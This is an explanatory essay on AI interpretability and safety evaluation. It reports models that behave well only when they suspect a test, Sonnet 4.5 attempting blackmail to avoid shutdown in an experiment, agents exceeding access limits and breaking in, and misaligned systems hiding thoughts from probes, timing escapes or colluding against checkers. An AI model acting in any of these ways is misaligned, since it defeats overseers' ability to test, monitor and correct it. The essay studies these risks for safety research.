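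White-box methods also let researchers test whether a model behaves well because it suspects it is being tested. In its 2025 safety assessment of Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic suppressed the model's internal representations of fake or suspicious scenarios, and the model misbehaved more in some cases. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda calls Anthropic's work on the model's evaluation awareness "great" and says it influenced his thinking about interpretability.

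A later experiment used the Jacobian lens to test the same model, Sonnet 4.5, more precisely. The model played an email assistant that discovered an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the assistant down. Researchers ran each of six versions of the scenario 30 times. Sonnet never attempted blackmail, but in 71% of runs it described the situation as a test in its written reasoning. The lens showed the words "fake" and "fictional" before Sonnet had written anything.

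The researchers then removed the directions for those words and others like them, such as "scenario" and "simulation". Sonnet then described the situation as a test in only 3% of runs, and it attempted blackmail in 13 of 180, or 7%. It still refused in most of the other runs, usually on ethical grounds. Suspicion of a test was therefore only one reason for its good behaviour. The intervention may have disturbed other parts of Sonnet's reasoning, so 7% is not an estimate of how often it would blackmail someone in real life.

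NLAs suggest that models often recognise tests without mentioning it. Anthropic found signs in Opus 4.6's activations that the model suspected a test on 26% of SWE-bench Verified problems, compared with less than 1% of real conversations. The figure was 16% on a test of whether the model would take destructive actions while coding, although the model never said it suspected a test. The signs became more frequent when researchers steered the model towards evaluation awareness and generally less frequent when they made the questions more realistic.

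Šekrst and Geld accept that the NLA tracks some difference between tests and real use, but doubt that this must be a belief about being tested. The activations might represent something simpler, such as an artificial-looking prompt. The distinction may not matter much for deciding how much to trust a test, because either could make a model behave differently.

On the blackmail test, NLAs also detected awareness in Opus 4.6 less often than the model expressed it in writing. The researchers sampled 50 random points from each response, which could run to thousands of tokens. If the relevant passage made up 1% of a response, the sample would miss it about 61% of the time (0.99⁵⁰). But NLAs often detected nothing even at points next to a written statement of suspicion.

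### Two teams change direction

By July 2025, according to the podcaster Robert Wiblin, Nanda had given up hope of fully reverse-engineering AI models. Nanda doubts that any one method will become highly reliable, but he thought that finding 90% of a model's concepts 90% of the time would be useful alongside other methods. On 1 December 2025, his team at Google DeepMind announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) that it had moved from "ambitious reverse-engineering" to working directly on safety problems.

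The team made the change partly because it is hard to know whether an attractive explanation represents progress. The team wants researchers to choose a measurable task that stands in for a safety problem, try the simplest methods first, including prompting and reading the chain of thought, and develop something more complex only if those fail. In the team's own work, sparse autoencoders might have looked more useful than they were if the team had not compared them with ordinary probes.

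*The pragmatic interpretability trap* objects that such comparisons reward whatever improves a score, even if nobody understands the model any better. White-box tools take more resources than black-box ones, but have to beat them on tasks that black-box tools may already do well. *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* argues that both approaches have merit. The Russian answers show why exploration still matters, because nobody would have set up a task to detect mistranslated training data before suspecting that it existed. But the researchers also confirmed their suspicion by finding the data, which is the kind of check DeepMind's team wants.

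Anthropic's team has moved in a similar direction. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026), Lindsey writes that the team's main aim had been to understand neural networks fully by breaking them into interpretable parts, but that it now gives more weight to work that can help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Lindsey reports that fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, while translating activations into text is going better. Anthropic also needs the tools sooner than it expected, because its newer models can solve harder problems without writing out their reasoning and it has had real incidents to investigate.

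Anthropic now monitors models in use with systems based on tools that turn activations into text. That is considerable progress since May, when the company considered NLAs impractical for large-scale monitoring during training. But Lindsey says these tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

In 2025, Amodei described Anthropic's goal of reliably detecting most model problems by 2027. With less than a month of 2026 left, Anthropic has not reached it. The auditing agents usually failed to find a motive that researchers had planted, and Anthropic's pre-release checks missed the recklessness that Mythos 5 later showed. Amodei's longer forecast of five to ten years could still come true, and the change of direction may make that more likely, because the forecast did not depend on explaining every mechanism.

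### Which questions can the tools answer?

Researchers can now often answer narrow questions about a particular response. They can check whether a concept such as "Texas" or "fictional" was active, and change it to test whether it affected what the model did. They can sometimes trace strange behaviour to faulty training data. They can also tell which of two sets of tests makes a model more suspicious that it is being tested, although Fraser-Taliente and colleagues caution that a reading of 20% does not mean the model estimates a 20% chance of a test.

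The tools cannot rule out a hidden aim in a model, because a search that finds nothing may have used the wrong layer, the wrong part of the transcript or the wrong kind of tool. A model may also be unable to put some information into words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that a model with a backdoor might be unable to describe the trigger, even if mechanistic methods could detect it. NLAs also do not explain how a model carries out a calculation or combines information from different layers.

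The Jacobian lens misses much of what a model does automatically. Anthropic gave Claude a passage in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the activations that the lens reads. Claude said the passage was in French when asked to identify the language, and named Victor Hugo when asked for a famous author in that language. But when asked to continue the passage, it did so in fluent Spanish. The patterns that the lens reads account for less than a tenth of Claude's internal activity, and Anthropic's researchers warn that a misaligned behaviour might also become so well practised that it no longer involves those patterns.

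## Can an AI system be safe if nobody understands it?

Tools for inspecting a model's internals cannot yet rule out a hidden aim, and some researchers think AI safety should not depend on such tools. People already rely on medicines that nobody can fully explain and on colleagues whose brains nobody has examined. These researchers would judge a system by how it performs under careful testing and by what limits the damage when it fails. Their argument is strong for a system that does one job under human supervision. It is weaker when a system can recognise tests, when developers replace it every few months, and when one failure could do irreversible damage.

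### The debate of 2017

On 7 December 2017, four researchers debated whether interpretability is necessary in machine learning. They met in Long Beach, California, at the field's leading conference, then called NIPS. Rich Caruana and Patrice Simard of Microsoft argued that it is. Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Facebook, and Kilian Weinberger of Cornell University argued that it is not. Caruana and Simard had helped organise the symposium that hosted the debate, according to its proceedings, *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2017).

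Caruana's best-known example, which he had also presented that February in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* (2017), came from the mid-1990s. Researchers trained several kinds of model on hospital records to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die. A neural network was the most accurate. But a simpler model, whose rules people could read, had learned that asthma lowered the risk of death. Pneumonia patients with asthma did die less often in the records, because hospitals gave them more intensive care. A hospital using this model to decide whom to admit would have sent home some of its most vulnerable patients. The neural network had probably learned the same pattern, but nobody could inspect it to check.

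Ordinary testing would not have caught the asthma rule. Researchers usually test a model on records they kept back from training, and those records contained the same pattern, so the rule would have improved the model's score. Caruana argued that people notice such faults during testing only if they can interpret the model.

LeCun replied that testing still matters most. Doctors used aspirin for decades before anyone discovered, around 1970, how it works. Drugs go through staged trials, which stop if too many people die. LeCun conceded only that testers have to be careful. A trial in which the model really decided whom to admit would have exposed the asthma rule, though probably by harming patients.

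At the NIPS conference, Ali Rahimi of Google compared machine learning to alchemy because researchers relied on methods they could not explain. In *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, Yann LeCun answered that working inventions have almost always come before the theory that explains them. Steam engines, for example, came before thermodynamics. Their boilers also exploded and killed many people, and making them safe took inspection and better design as well as theory.

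### The black-box surgeon

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, posted the most famous version of the argument on Twitter in February 2020. He asked readers to imagine that they had cancer and could choose between a human surgeon with an 80% cure rate and an AI surgeon with a 90% cure rate that could not explain how it worked. He then asked, "Do you want the AI surgeon to be illegal?"

The researcher Kate Crawford replied that it matters who is in the remaining 10%. If developers had trained the AI surgeon mostly on data from white men, it might do consistently worse for Black people and women. *Bias and the Myth of the Objective Average*, an essay on the exchange, adds that the best choice depends on how far the two surgeons' failures overlap. If the AI fails only with patients whom the human would also fail, everyone should choose the AI. If the failures are unrelated, both surgeons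 would fail only 2% of patients (10% of 20%). A hospital that knew which surgeon suited which patient could then cure up to 98%.

In *The AI/ML Wars*, the philosopher of statistics Deborah Mayo (2022) questions the cure rates, because the hardest cases may go to the human surgeon. Hinton's defenders can accept all these points. A randomised trial that reported results for different kinds of patient would answer both Crawford and Mayo, and nobody would have to know how the AI surgeon worked.

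Cynthia Rudin of Duke University rejects the choice itself. Rudin (2018), in *Please Stop Explaining Black Box Models for High Stakes Decisions*, urged developers to build models that people can understand from the start, instead of building a black box and trying to explain it afterwards. Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, write that Hinton's kind of dilemma is "moot once someone builds an interpretable robotic surgeon". To build an interpretable model, a developer can add a penalty for complexity to the quantity that training minimises:

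average error + C × complexity

A decision tree sorts cases through a series of simple questions, and its complexity might be the number of possible end points. The constant C sets how much accuracy the developer would give up for a simpler tree.

Rudin and colleagues argue that developers often lose no accuracy by choosing models that people can understand. American courts use a secret commercial formula called COMPAS to predict whether people will reoffend. It can require more than 130 pieces of information, but it seems to be no more accurate than a small decision tree that uses only a few. In AIhub's *On Rashomon sets, the mathematics of simplicity* (2026), Rudin describes working on New York's power grid, where a black-box model suggested repairs that made no sense. After Rudin switched to simple models, the grid's engineers could point out mistakes in the models and the data, and accuracy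 rose well above that of the black box.

This answer does not yet work for language models. Rudin says in the same interview that "we currently have no idea how to make large language models interpretable". Without an interpretable option, Hinton's choice still applies to these systems.

Hinton has become much more worried about AI in general. He left Google in 2023 to speak freely about its dangers, and in 2026 he, Chan and other researchers warned about an intelligence explosion. These warnings are consistent with his tweet, because a machine that operates on tumours is very different from one that outperforms the people supervising it. LeCun has consistently dismissed fears that AI will escape human control.

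### Medicines and colleagues

*On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* (Blackman and Veerapen, 2025) reviewed 34 papers on whether medical AI has to be explainable and found no consensus. The most influential opponent of requiring explainability is the philosopher Alex John London, who argues that medicine knows too little about causes to insist on explanations. He says rigorous trials are often more reliable than the theories meant to explain their results.

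London's examples include aspirin and lithium, which doctors prescribed for years without knowing how they worked. *The Deception of Certainty* explains that London also points to treatments based on causal theories that turned out to be wrong. In the 1980s, for example, many doctors gave heart attack survivors drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats, because irregular heartbeats often come before sudden death. A large trial then found that two of the drugs more than doubled the death rate. Patients would have been safer if their doctors had waited for the trial instead of relying on a causal explanation.

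Scherer (2017), in *On AI, Prescription Drugs, and Managing the Risks*, notes that Edward Jenner developed a smallpox vaccine in the 1790s, about a century before anyone discovered viruses. Scherer argues that society accepts medicines it doesn't understand because companies must test them thoroughly before selling them, and wants opaque AI systems to be tested more extensively than earlier software was.

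Human experts are opaque too. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* (2024) points out that doctors admit patients to intensive care partly on intuition, and that nobody holds them to the standard of explanation that some people demand of AI. A surgeon can explain a decision afterwards, but the reasons the surgeon believes in may not be the ones that caused it. Explanations can even do harm, because medical staff who use a model that seems explainable may trust it too much and notice fewer of its serious mistakes.

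These comparisons fit AI less well than they first appear to. A drug's effects usually carry over from the trial to other hospitals, whereas an AI model can fail in another hospital in the same city. Blackman and Veerapen cite an eye-screening model that had outperformed specialists during its development. In a hospital in Thailand, poor lighting made many of the images too low in quality for it to grade. They reply that closely examining how developers trained and tested a model can reveal such weaknesses, and that an explainable model might have them too.

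However, Blackman and Veerapen are defending AI that advises a doctor. They find the case against black boxes that act on their own compelling, and AI agents that run experiments for hours without supervision are much closer to such systems. Millions of copies of a model share its flaws, so a flaw can endanger far more people than one surgeon's bad habit. People also trust their colleagues for reasons other than their records, since professional licences, watchful co-workers and the threat of dismissal limit what a bad surgeon can do.

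### Can anyone explain a system this complex?

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, takes the risk of catastrophe seriously but thinks researchers have put too much effort into mechanistic interpretability. *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), which he wrote with Laura Hiscott for AI Frontiers, argues that a complete explanation of a large model may be impossible. Meteorologists forecast the weather without following every molecule, and few psychologists try to explain someone's behaviour neuron by neuron.

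A leading model's weights take up terabytes. An explanation short enough for a person to keep in mind might be a kilobyte, about a billionth as much. If a text that short captured everything the model did, nobody would have needed such a large model. Hinton made a similar point in 2018 about recognising pedestrians in images, arguing that if simple rules could do it, programmers would have solved the problem long ago.

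A short explanation also leaves out unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones. Hendrycks and Hiscott cite a 2023 study in which DeepMind researchers spent months studying Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion weights. The researchers found a group of components that seemed to handle one task, but when the task's format changed slightly, those components accounted for less of the model's performance.

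There is good reason not to expect a complete explanation of an AI model, but safety may not require one. Someone who wants to know whether a model invented a test result does not need a summary of everything else the model can do. Hendrycks and Hiscott still favour looking inside models through representation engineering, which detects and changes broad patterns of activity across many neurons, much as probes and steering do. Their judgement that interpretability had produced almost no returns was harsh in May 2025 and is harder to defend now. White-box tools have since helped Anthropic trace Claude's unexpected Russian answers to faulty training data.

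Segerie (2023), in *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, objects that whatever people hope to do with interpretability, they can probably do better without it. For example, researchers measured models' performance during training and found that models suddenly become able to copy repeated sequences. Interpretability only explained the jump afterwards. Segerie predicts that if a laboratory discovers deception in a model, it will most likely do so by prompting the model. Researchers could also check whether a model's answers are consistent, have AI systems check one another, and study small models trained to deceive.

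The agent incidents of 2026 mostly support Segerie's argument, because Anthropic learned more from replaying Mythos 5's attack than from translating its activations. But natural language autoencoders helped auditing agents find a planted motive more often.

### Safety outside the model

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, think the whole dispute gives too much attention to the model. Their example in *AI safety is not a model property* (2024) is phishing emails, which trick people into opening a malicious link or attachment. An email about an urgent deadline could be part of an attack or an ordinary day's work. The model that writes it usually isn't given enough information to distinguish the two, because the malicious part is on a separate web page, so even a perfect understanding of the model would not help. Email filters can stop the attack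 whether a person or a model wrote the message. Narayanan and Kapoor were writing mainly about misuse, and they say the argument applies less strongly to accidents.

To guard against misaligned AI, *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) proposes giving each system only the access it needs for its task, stopping it automatically when it crosses a safety threshold, and making its actions reversible. It also suggests that simpler, more reliable AI systems could oversee more capable ones. These measures are close to traditional safety engineering. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) explains that engineers judge a self-driving car for particular roads, speeds and weather, while safety work on leading AI models usually considers the model apart from any specific use.

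Narayanan and Kapoor also expect institutions to reward caution. Waymo, which reportedly has a strong safety culture, leads the self-driving industry, while Uber had to sell its self-driving unit and Cruise fell behind after regulators revoked its licence. They admit that the same pressures have not worked on social media companies, because it is much harder to prove that a recommendation algorithm caused a particular harm.

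The break-ins of 2026 fit their main point, since better isolation would have prevented much of the damage. But two leading companies had missed fairly simple precautions, which is evidence against relying on incentives. OpenAI's agents also got past the limits on their access.

AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes that control is sufficient without alignment. Controls that contain today's models may not contain a system that is better than its overseers at finding security flaws. An intelligence explosion would also happen largely inside AI companies, before a new system reached the customers, regulators and email filters that Narayanan and Kapoor rely on. *AI safety is sometimes a model property* (2024) takes the sensible middle position that some safeguards belong in the model and others around it. Narayanan and Kapoor have not changed their position, and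 in May 2026 they set out the drawbacks of extraordinary government intervention, as Berkman Klein Center's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026) notes.

### What a clean record can prove

If people are to trust opaque systems on their records, it matters how much a record can prove. Suppose a system fails with probability p each time someone uses it, and each use is independent of the others. The chance of seeing no failures in n tests is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−np) when p is small. Because e⁻³ is about 0.05, a system with np above 3 would have less than a 5% chance of producing a clean record. Testers who see no failures can therefore be 95% confident that

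p < 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 100,000 tests without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.003%, or about one failure in 33,000 uses. If people use the system ten million times a day, a failure rate at that bound would mean about 300 failures a day. The true number may be zero, but the tests cannot establish that. Lowering the bound to one failure a day would take 30 million tests without a failure.

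Three hundred bad summaries a day would do little harm, but people might want less than a 1% chance per year of even one failure that leads to loss of control. For a system used ten million times a day, showing this by testing alone would take about 1.1 trillion tests without such a failure, equivalent to 300 years of use.

Aircraft engineers combine test flights with knowledge of how the parts work and how they fail, because showing that a new design is safe through flights alone could take centuries. Developers of an opaque AI system have much less of that knowledge, so they have to rely more on testing or on safeguards around the system.

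### When tests stop resembling use

The rule of three holds only if the tests are like real use. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a tool from the software company Epic that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool was accurate in the company's validation, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which helped it identify sepsis in old records but couldn't help it warn doctors early. Someone who could read the model might have spotted the mistake.

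Clean tests are weaker evidence if the model can recognise a test and always behaves well when it does. Suppose it recognises 90% of them. Then only 10,000 of the 100,000 clean tests are evidence of how it behaves when it doesn't recognise a test, and the bound rises tenfold, to about 3,000 failures a day. If the model recognises every test, the clean record is no evidence of how it behaves elsewhere.

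No one knows how often any leading model suspects it is being tested. What a model writes gives only a rough minimum, since it can suspect a test without saying so. Models don't necessarily behave badly when they suspect nothing, as Sonnet 4.5's refusals in the blackmail experiment showed. A model that has learned that strange situations are usually tests may also mistake a real one for a test and act recklessly, which is one possible reading of Mythos 5's break-in.

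The comparison with medicine fails here because an AI model, unlike a drug, may recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. Employees are a closer comparison, since they also behave differently when they know someone is watching, and employers respond with unannounced checks. AI developers can do something similar by building tests from real tasks, and Anthropic found that more realistic questions generally reduced the signs that a model suspected a test. Testers can also edit a model's chain of thought so that it appears to have concluded that the situation is real. These methods increase the number of informative tests, but testers still have to guess how many tests are informative.

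Records also go out of date. Aspirin stays the same drug, but AI companies replace their models every few months. The old model's record is some guide to the new one, but seemingly small changes in training can matter a great deal. At ten million uses a day, three months without a failure would lower the upper bound on the failure rate to about one in 300 million uses, but by then the company might be about to retire the model. If faster AI research produced new generations every few weeks, each record would be even shorter.

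Defenders reply that a company can release a model in stages, first to a few users or for tasks where mistakes do little harm, and extend its use as the record of safe use grows. Ten thousand uses a day for a month without a failure would put the bound on the failure rate at one in 100,000. This evidence comes from real use, so it avoids many of the problems of artificial tests. But competition gives companies a reason to shorten the stages, and a model may do risky work inside the company before its release begins.

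Staged release also works only if people notice failures and survive them. Drug trials can reveal dangers because a bad drug harms patients a few at a time, and doctors can stop giving it. If an AI system's first serious failure gave it lasting control over its own servers, people would learn of the danger too late to shut it down. The failure rate might also change over time, because a misaligned system could behave well while misbehaviour was likely to fail, then misbehave once it had a real chance of success.

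The best reply to this is layered safeguards. Suppose a dangerous action has to get past three barriers that fail independently, each of which lets through no more than 1% of attempts. At most one attempt in a million would get past all three. By the rule of three, 300 attempts without a breach are enough to support the 1% figure for one barrier, so testers would need about 900 attempts in total. If they tested the three barriers only as a combined system, they would need three million attempts to support the one-in-a-million figure. Layering therefore makes the black-box position far more practical, provided that the barriers do fail independently.

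### Combining methods whose errors differ

In May 2025, after reading Amodei's essay, Neel Nanda argued that neither white-box nor black-box methods would make safeguards for superintelligent systems highly reliable without a major breakthrough. By "highly reliable" he meant something like a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe. He had once believed that interpretability was the only realistic way to make safeguards for powerful AI that reliable.

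Nanda accepted that a deceptive model could tell its testers whatever they wanted to hear. But he thought people who made this objection did not hold interpretability to the same standard, since white-box searches can miss deception too. Models seem to contain many messy special cases, and nobody can say whether understanding 90% or 99.99% of a model would be enough. A sufficiently capable system might also learn to arrange its internal computations so that interpretability tools could not read them.

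He therefore proposed combining imperfect methods whose errors have little to do with one another. If two monitors each miss a share p of dangerous actions, the chance that both miss the same one is

p² + ρp(1 − p)

where ρ is the correlation between their errors. For two monitors that each miss 10%, the result is 1% if the errors are unrelated and 5.5% if the correlation is 0.5. Replacing one of them with a much worse tool, which misses 30% but whose errors are unrelated to the other's, brings the figure down to 3%. A white-box method can therefore be worth having even if it is less accurate than reading what the model writes.

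In Nanda's scheme, a probe that detects something suspicious triggers a slower check, such as having another model read the chain of thought. Researchers could also use white-box tools to make a model less likely to recognise a test, or to suggest explanations for strange behaviour that they could then confirm by other means, and Anthropic has since done both.

Reading the chain of thought looks like a weaker part of this plan than it did in 2025. Nanda considered it one of the easier ways to make early powerful systems safer, but models such as Astra can now do much more without a chain of thought. It is also hard to guarantee that safeguards will fail independently against a capable opponent. Accidents affect different safeguards at different times, but a system trying to escape could wait until all of them were likely to fail.

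Nanda did not expect his combination of methods to make superintelligence safe. He thought people could decide not to build it, rely on less capable AI systems to find better methods first, or deploy it without fully reliable safeguards and "roll the dice". Whichever they chose, he wanted them to do as much as possible beforehand to improve the odds.

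## Would understanding an AI system be enough to keep it safe?

Even if researchers could read an AI model's aims as easily as they now read its answers, they would still need a way to change a bad aim and to know that training had removed it rather than hidden it. They would also have to understand the explanation of the model's aims, and trust any AI system that wrote it. Each of these problems has a partial answer. Some researchers prefer mathematical proof, which can hold even for a system nobody understands, but so far people can prove much more about software than about its effects on the world.

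### Finding a bad aim does not remove it

Yudkowsky and Soares support interpretability research, but they don't expect it to be enough. In their online supplement, they say they once urged a large foundation to spend a billion dollars on it, if the foundation could find a way to. In *AGI Ruin*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Yudkowsky argues that people could learn that a moderately powerful system plans to kill people and still not know how to build a more powerful one that doesn't. He imagines DeepMind refusing to run the dangerous system and Facebook destroying the world two years later.

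Researchers have repaired some faults after seeing them. For instance, Anthropic traced Claude's Russian answers to badly translated training data. That fault had a single cause, but if many parts of training favour a bad aim, the aim might come back however often developers retrain the model.

Finding a dangerous aim in a model is useful even if developers can't remove it. They could stop using the model, or train several versions differently and see which ones acquire the aim. They could also show other companies the kind of "red-handed" evidence that Amodei said was missing in 2025. Yudkowsky's story assumes that rivals would carry on regardless, but that is a claim about how companies and governments would behave, not about interpretability.

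### Hiding the sign and keeping the fault

The obvious use of a tool that detects bad thoughts is to penalise the model for them, but this can make the thoughts harder to detect. Yudkowsky warns that "optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability". If a probe scores the activations h as w·h, penalising that score pushes h in the direction −w. This may remove the thought, or it may move the same information to a direction the probe does not read, and either change lowers the penalty equally. Google's accidental penalty on written reasoning had the second kind of effect.

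Developers avoid training models to evade the tool if they use it only to reject finished models. Suppose 100 of 1,000 models have a bad aim, and the tool catches 90 of them with no false alarms. Of the 910 models left, ten (1.1%) are bad. Running the tool again would not help, because it cannot detect the fault in those ten.

An older essay, *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, compared training for transparency to asking students to show their work, but warned that a model might learn only to look transparent. The debate resumed in February 2026, when Goodfire, the company where Cammarata works, proposed using interpretability to guide what a model learns. Developers would work out what a training example is about to teach the model, then change what the model learns from it. *Goodfire and Training on Interpretability* describes the method as splitting each adjustment to the weights into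 meaningful parts and applying only some of them. For example, a clear but flattering answer might teach both clarity and flattery, and developers would apply only the part that teaches clarity.

This differs from punishing a model for a thought it already has, because the model never learns the flattery. But the method works only if the parts represent what researchers think they do. The post leaves open whether the difference is enough to avoid the usual problem.

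The details of the training probably matter a great deal. A reader replying to Neel Nanda's *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* worried most about probes that researchers keep refitting during training, say every 100 steps. Training against a fixed probe blocks one direction, and researchers can probably fit a new probe afterwards. If they keep refitting the probe as the information moves, the model may learn to store it in a form no probe can easily read. The reader added that, unfortunately, refitting probably also makes the training more effective.

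*Deep Deceptiveness* argues, more pessimistically, that deception could return even if training removed every thought that looked deceptive. An AI might learn general skills that are harmless separately, such as predicting how people will react and leaving out unnecessary detail, and combine them to mislead people. The essay supports this with a made-up story, which describes one way training could fail but does not show how likely that failure is.

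### Explanations too long or too strange to follow

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, doubts that people could understand the most advanced systems even with perfect tools. In *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), he calls a decision unexplainable if no account of it can be both completely accurate and comprehensible, and incomprehensible if no human could completely understand any completely accurate one.

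Yampolskiy's example is a neural network that approves mortgages using a hundred facts about each applicant. Giving an applicant all hundred facts and every weight would explain nothing. The bank could instead name the two most important facts, but the other 98 also contributed, and a decision based on those two alone might have been different.

Yampolskiy uses a result about compression to argue that this is a general problem. A useful explanation has to be shorter than the model without losing anything relevant. There are 2ᴺ strings of N binary digits but only 2ᴺ − 1 shorter strings, so no method can shorten every string without losing information. The result is correct, but most strings have no pattern, whereas training works by finding patterns. The clock network's weights are tables of decimals, but one line of trigonometry explains what they do. We cannot work out by counting strings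 how many of a larger model's decisions have such a short explanation.

Another of Yampolskiy's examples points to a way round the problem, which is to have a computer verify explanations that are too long for anyone to follow. A chess program could justify sacrificing its queen by showing that this forces checkmate in 12 moves. If the opponent has three legal replies each time, the full demonstration covers 3¹¹, or 177,147, lines of play. No player would read them all, but a computer could check them quickly.

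Unfamiliar concepts may be a harder problem than length. Yudkowsky writes that someone from the thirteenth century could study the design of an air conditioner and still not see why cold air comes out, because the design relies on physical laws that nobody knew then. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* replies to pessimists that neural networks are closed, deterministic systems that people built. Researchers can therefore rerun them and change any number inside, which makes experiments much easier. But easier experiments do not guarantee that people already have the concepts they need to interpret the results.

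Much of Yampolskiy's argument depends on the demand for complete accuracy. Tamlyn Hunt accepts that demand in Scientific American's *AI Safety Research Only Enables the Dangers of Runaway Superintelligence*, arguing that a superintelligence would exploit any gap. Jan Leike, then OpenAI's head of AI safety, told Hunt that "there is no 'perfect' in the real world", only good enough and not good enough. Yampolskiy thought safety research might raise the chance of controllable AI from 1% to perhaps 2%.

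Leike's standard is the right one for catching a particular fault, because that does not require a complete explanation of the model. Showing that a model has no dangerous plan at all requires something much closer to the complete explanation that Yampolskiy considers impossible.

### When AI systems do the explaining

In a fast intelligence explosion, people would not have time to interpret each new system, so AI would have to do it. AI has already begun doing this work. Anthropic trains Claude to translate its own activations into text, and the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack relied on copies of a model that had taken part in it. If an AI interpreter shares a flaw with the system it studies, it may not report that flaw.

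Yudkowsky expects sufficiently advanced systems to go further and cooperate against people. In his example, an AI that wants staples designs a machine, and an AI that wants paperclips checks the design. The designer could commit to sharing half the universe with any checker that lets the design through. The checker would have to verify that commitment, which Yudkowsky says rules out systems of human-level intelligence. His argument therefore applies to much later systems than those that might begin an intelligence explosion.

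Developers could use an older model with a longer track record as the interpreter, and plant faults to see how many it finds. However, this test only measures how well it finds the kinds of fault people thought to plant. A better solution is to ask AI for mathematical proofs, which people can check without trusting the AI that produced them. A program of a few hundred lines, short enough for people to read in full, can do the checking.

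### How guaranteed safe AI would work

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, propose making AI systems supply proofs that their actions are safe. Even an inscrutable system could do this, and the proofs would be valid whether or not the system was aligned. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, a group that includes Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, turned the idea into a general design with three parts:

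- A world model describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect the world.
- A safety specification states which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier proves that the AI, or a particular output, meets the specification if the world model is right. It may instead prove an upper limit on the probability of failure.

This design requires proof that an action is safe, whereas Schmidhuber's Gödel machine must prove that a change is useful. People would have to understand the world model and the specification, but not the AI. Dalrymple and colleagues think this may be much easier than understanding the AI, just as the rules of chess are far simpler than a program that plays chess well.

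A small example shows how strong such a guarantee can be. Suppose an opaque AI agent may spend up to £100, and every payment goes through a short program. The program stores the remaining balance, b, which starts at 100. It approves a payment of x only if x is above zero and no greater than b, and then subtracts x from b. The specification is that total payments never exceed £100.

The balance, b, starts at £100. No request can make it negative, because the program either refuses and leaves b unchanged or subtracts an amount no larger than b. Total payments equal 100 − b, so they can never exceed £100. This argument covers every possible series of requests, including ones no tester would think of, and it doesn't require anyone to know how the agent works.

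The proof guarantees only what the specification states. If the programmer forgot to require that x be above zero, and asked only for a proof that the balance never falls below zero, the proof would still succeed. But the agent could request a payment of −£1,000, raise its balance to £1,100 and spend it all.

### Why the physical world is harder

Dalrymple and colleagues also want to prove that DNA synthesis machines are safe. A programmer could prove that a machine's software rejects every sequence on a list of known pathogens, because this only involves comparing strings of letters. Proving that the machine will never make anything harmful would require a trusted model of what any sequence might do in a human body.

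Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* explains how far away that is. One of the most advanced simulations of 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of a single very simple cell, whereas a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Hatfield-Dodds (2024), in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, says the proposal would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. A reader of Dickson's article objected that his argument was unfair because the original papers also suggest narrower guarantees, such as a machine that cannot make certain pathogens. Those guarantees are more realistic, but they don't cover a new pathogen that an AI designs.

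Dickson mainly argues that proofs apply to symbols, not to the world. Engineers used formal methods to check the software that helped land the Perseverance rover on Mars, but they did not prove that the rover would land. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and Dickson cites an analysis that attributes about 20% of the risk to software. Perfect software would therefore lower the failure rate only from about 50% to about 40%.

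Dalrymple and colleagues accept that a world model can be wrong, and show how to allow for it. If the chance of an error is at most ε at each step, a plan that is provably safe in the model is safe in reality with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

over n steps. With an error rate of one in a thousand, a proof covering 1,000 steps guarantees only a 37% chance of safety. Raising that to 99.9% would take an error rate of about one in a million. Developers could also verify shorter periods, watch for signs that the model is wrong, and switch to a simple backup system when they find one.

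Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a software-testing tool used by about a million developers, thinks relying on a world model replaces one problem with another, because someone still has to show that the model matches reality. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. They add that if an AI can predict the world well enough to carry out a dangerous plan, accurate world models must be possible. The first reply is convincing. The second is weaker, because the AI's own model might be as opaque as the rest of it, and a model accurate enough for one dangerous plan to succeed may not be accurate enough to guarantee that none will.

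Hatfield-Dodds also says that even small language models are far too large for existing tools to verify. This is a serious objection to proving things about a model's weights, but not to checking its outputs, which is what the spending program does. Tegmark and Omohundro suggest avoiding the weights by having AI rewrite what a network has learned as ordinary, provable code. Hatfield-Dodds doubts that such code could compete with machine learning at the tasks machine learning does best.

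Other critics argue that proving an AI system safe is impossible in principle. Yampolskiy's *On Controllability of AI* (2020) claims that nobody could prove a system safe even if it were. Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence*, find that safety, trust and general intelligence are incompatible under strict definitions. Under these definitions, a safe system never makes a false claim, and a generally intelligent one always matches or exceeds human ability. The result does not apply to a system that does worse than people on a few unusual problems, and such a system could still be extremely powerful.

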